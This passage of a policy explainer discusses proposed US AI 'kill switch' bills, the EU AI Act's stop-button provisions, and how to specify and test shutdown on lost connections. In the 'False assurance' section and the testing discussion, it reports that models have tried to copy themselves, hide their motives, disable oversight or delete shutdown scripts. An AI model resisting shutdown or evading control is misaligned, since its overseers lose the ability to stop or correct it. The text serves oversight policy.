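A state law on lost connections could affect how a model operates nationwide, because one model often serves customers in every state. If one state required a model to stop after ten minutes without contact and another allowed a day, a company with a single permit system would have to follow the stricter rule everywhere. Lieu wants federal rules that states may exceed. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would instead bar states from adding certain obligations, including some on audits and incident reporting. An outline that its cosponsor Lori Trahan published in November would leave more protective state laws in force.

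### The European Union's stop button

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is law, but its duties for high-risk systems, which are used in areas such as hiring or the operation of critical infrastructure, do not yet apply. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to halt it in a "safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. Article 15 requires the system to be resilient to faults in itself and its surroundings, which a provider may achieve through backup or fail-safe plans.

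Neither article specifies what the system should do if the person with the stop button loses contact, and one could read them as conflicting. Article 14 requires effective human oversight while the system is in use, and a remote overseer who can't reach the system is not overseeing it, so the system should stop. Article 15 treats faults as something to withstand, which favours continuing. A provider could satisfy both by putting a second person with a stop button at the site. For a system without such a person, the phrase "safe state" doesn't settle whether to stop or continue, since the safe state may be off for a hiring tool and the last setting for a water-treatment controller.

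### Who should hold the switch

Some opponents fear that a government would misuse the power to stop AI systems. "Don't put the federal government or any government in charge of the kill switch," Kennedy said, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026). Lieu's bill is closer to Kennedy's position than it sounds, because DHS would get no direct access to a developer's servers and the company would carry out the order itself, according to Anadolu Agency. The two bills differ on whether a company can refuse.

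Kennedy's approach removes the risk that officials will shut down a company for political reasons, but it also lets a company leave its model on if it doesn't think the model is dangerous. In June the government wanted the models restricted, and if a law like Kennedy's had been the only one that applied, Anthropic could have declined.

Lieu's bill limits the government's power by requiring DHS to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence and to report each order to Congress. A federal appeals court can review the orders. These checks mostly apply after DHS issues an order. A company that used its full 48 hours to object could wait seven days for DHS to reply, by which time a mistaken shutdown would have cost $168 million at the earlier example's rate of $1 million an hour. The damage would be smaller if orders expired after a few days unless DHS renewed them.

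Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it remains "dangerously unclear" who would use these switches, what they would turn off and when that would be justified. Lieu's text is fairly clear about who would use them but vaguer about when a shutdown would be justified, since a "loss of control" could be a catastrophe or a customer-service agent that pursued a harmless goal nobody had set. The proportionality requirement is the main protection against a shutdown in the harmless case.

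### False assurance

Another objection is that a legal switch could make people feel safer than they are. Semafor's *US lawmakers propose AI kill switch bill* reports that models can resist by copying themselves, hiding their motives or disabling the switch, and that researchers have caught them trying all three. Charlotte Wilson of the security company Check Point told ITPro that AI runs on phones, laptops and networks as well as in data centres, and that "you'd have to find all of it" before shutting it down.

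Supporters of the bill treat the same evidence as a reason to act. In the announcement from Lieu's office, Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, cites controlled tests in which models tried to disable their oversight. Those tests support requiring companies to keep the switch beyond the model's reach, but the bill doesn't require this. A company could comply by putting a shutdown script on a machine that the model administers, and might not learn that the model could delete the script until DHS ordered a stop.

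The bill also leaves out models that anyone can download. Rep. Ted Lieu's office says he called them "a difficult problem" because a company can't fix a model after releasing it online. They may become part of an alert system later. The exclusion is reasonable for a law that works through companies, but it means the stop would not reach some capable models.

Technology executives disagree about how useful kill switches are. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, supports human-controlled switches. Bill Gates, who cofounded the company, considers them "not enough" and wants continuous automated monitoring, FOX 13 Seattle reports. A company needs both, because it needs monitoring to find a problem and a switch to stop it. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security told ITPro that a switch would set an emergency baseline for developers but wouldn't make AI secure by itself.

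### Disruption

Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked Kennedy's attempt to pass his bill quickly. Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could affect search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis. He proposed that a bipartisan committee study the risks first. Kennedy replied that another study would cause more delay, according to Anews. The New York Sun's *Rand Paul Spikes Kennedy’s Bill To Mandate AI ‘Kill Switches’* reports that Kennedy called his bill imperfect but necessary.

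The thresholds in Lieu's bill meet part of Paul's objection, because a small medical software company would not have to build anything. But if its product ran on a large model, the product would stop working whenever the model did. The bill requires DHS, when it writes its rules, to consider the risk to critical infrastructure and whether companies should have to be able to move dependent services to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. During an outage this helps only if the backup is already on site, because a hospital that has lost its connection can't download an earlier model.

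Supporters also argue that control helps the industry grow. "Brakes are the reason cars go fast," said Mark Beall, who leads the AI Policy Network, a group that backs Lieu's bill. He expects developers who can stop their agents to win customers in riskier markets. A hospital or bank might well prefer a supplier that can stop a faulty agent within minutes, but it would be less willing to use one whose entire service a government could switch off because of other users, as happened in June.

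### What a rule on lost connections would have to specify

A rule has to be specific enough for an inspector to tell whether a company has followed it. The table gives an example for the model with four data centres, using illustrative numbers from earlier examples.

| Part of the rule | Too vague to check | Specific enough to check |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The system must fail safely | When a site's permit lapses, the site drops to its fallback level |
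| Grace period | The system must respond promptly | The drop is complete within 11 minutes of the last renewal |
| Fallback level | The system runs at reduced capacity | Each site runs at most 500 chips, and no agent runs code on outside computers |
| Tests | The company tests the system regularly | Each site loses its control channel once a month, and an independent meter records when the chips stop |

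The rule should base a system's default behavior during a network failure on what the system can do. The thresholds in Lieu's bill measure cost and revenue, which are easy to audit but are weak indicators of potential harm. A chatbot and a cyber-capable agent could both exceed them, yet the two need different defaults, as an earlier section showed. One model may also need several defaults, depending on which tools each copy can use, much as US radio rules set time limits by location.

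The **grace period** should limit the whole delay, from the last renewal until the system has stopped or reached its fallback level. A rule that limited only the length of a permit would leave out clock error and the time the system needs to halt. The rule must also state who may lengthen the period before a hurricane or other expected outage and for how long. The 30-day allowance that Lieu's bill gives for technical defects should not apply to the default itself, or a company could let a model run for weeks without contact.

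For the **fallback level**, DHS could start from the bill's graduated measures, such as a lower rate of inference, a smaller allocation of computing power or a disabled capability. Under the bill, somebody orders these measures during an incident, which requires a working communication channel. A company could instead set a value for each in advance and store it at every site. As with the shared caps described earlier, the rule should express capacity as an absolute number for each site.

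Tests should disconnect the real channel while the system is running. A drill that sends a stop order over a healthy network doesn't test how the switch works in an outage. Regulators would also need more than an annual test. If a switch worked in all of ten tests, its true failure rate could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. Monthly tests at four sites would give 48 results in a year, and if all of them succeeded, the rate would be at most about 6%, at the same confidence level. Inspectors should choose some of the dates without telling the company and run some tests while agents are in the middle of long tasks, when they have the most reason to interfere.
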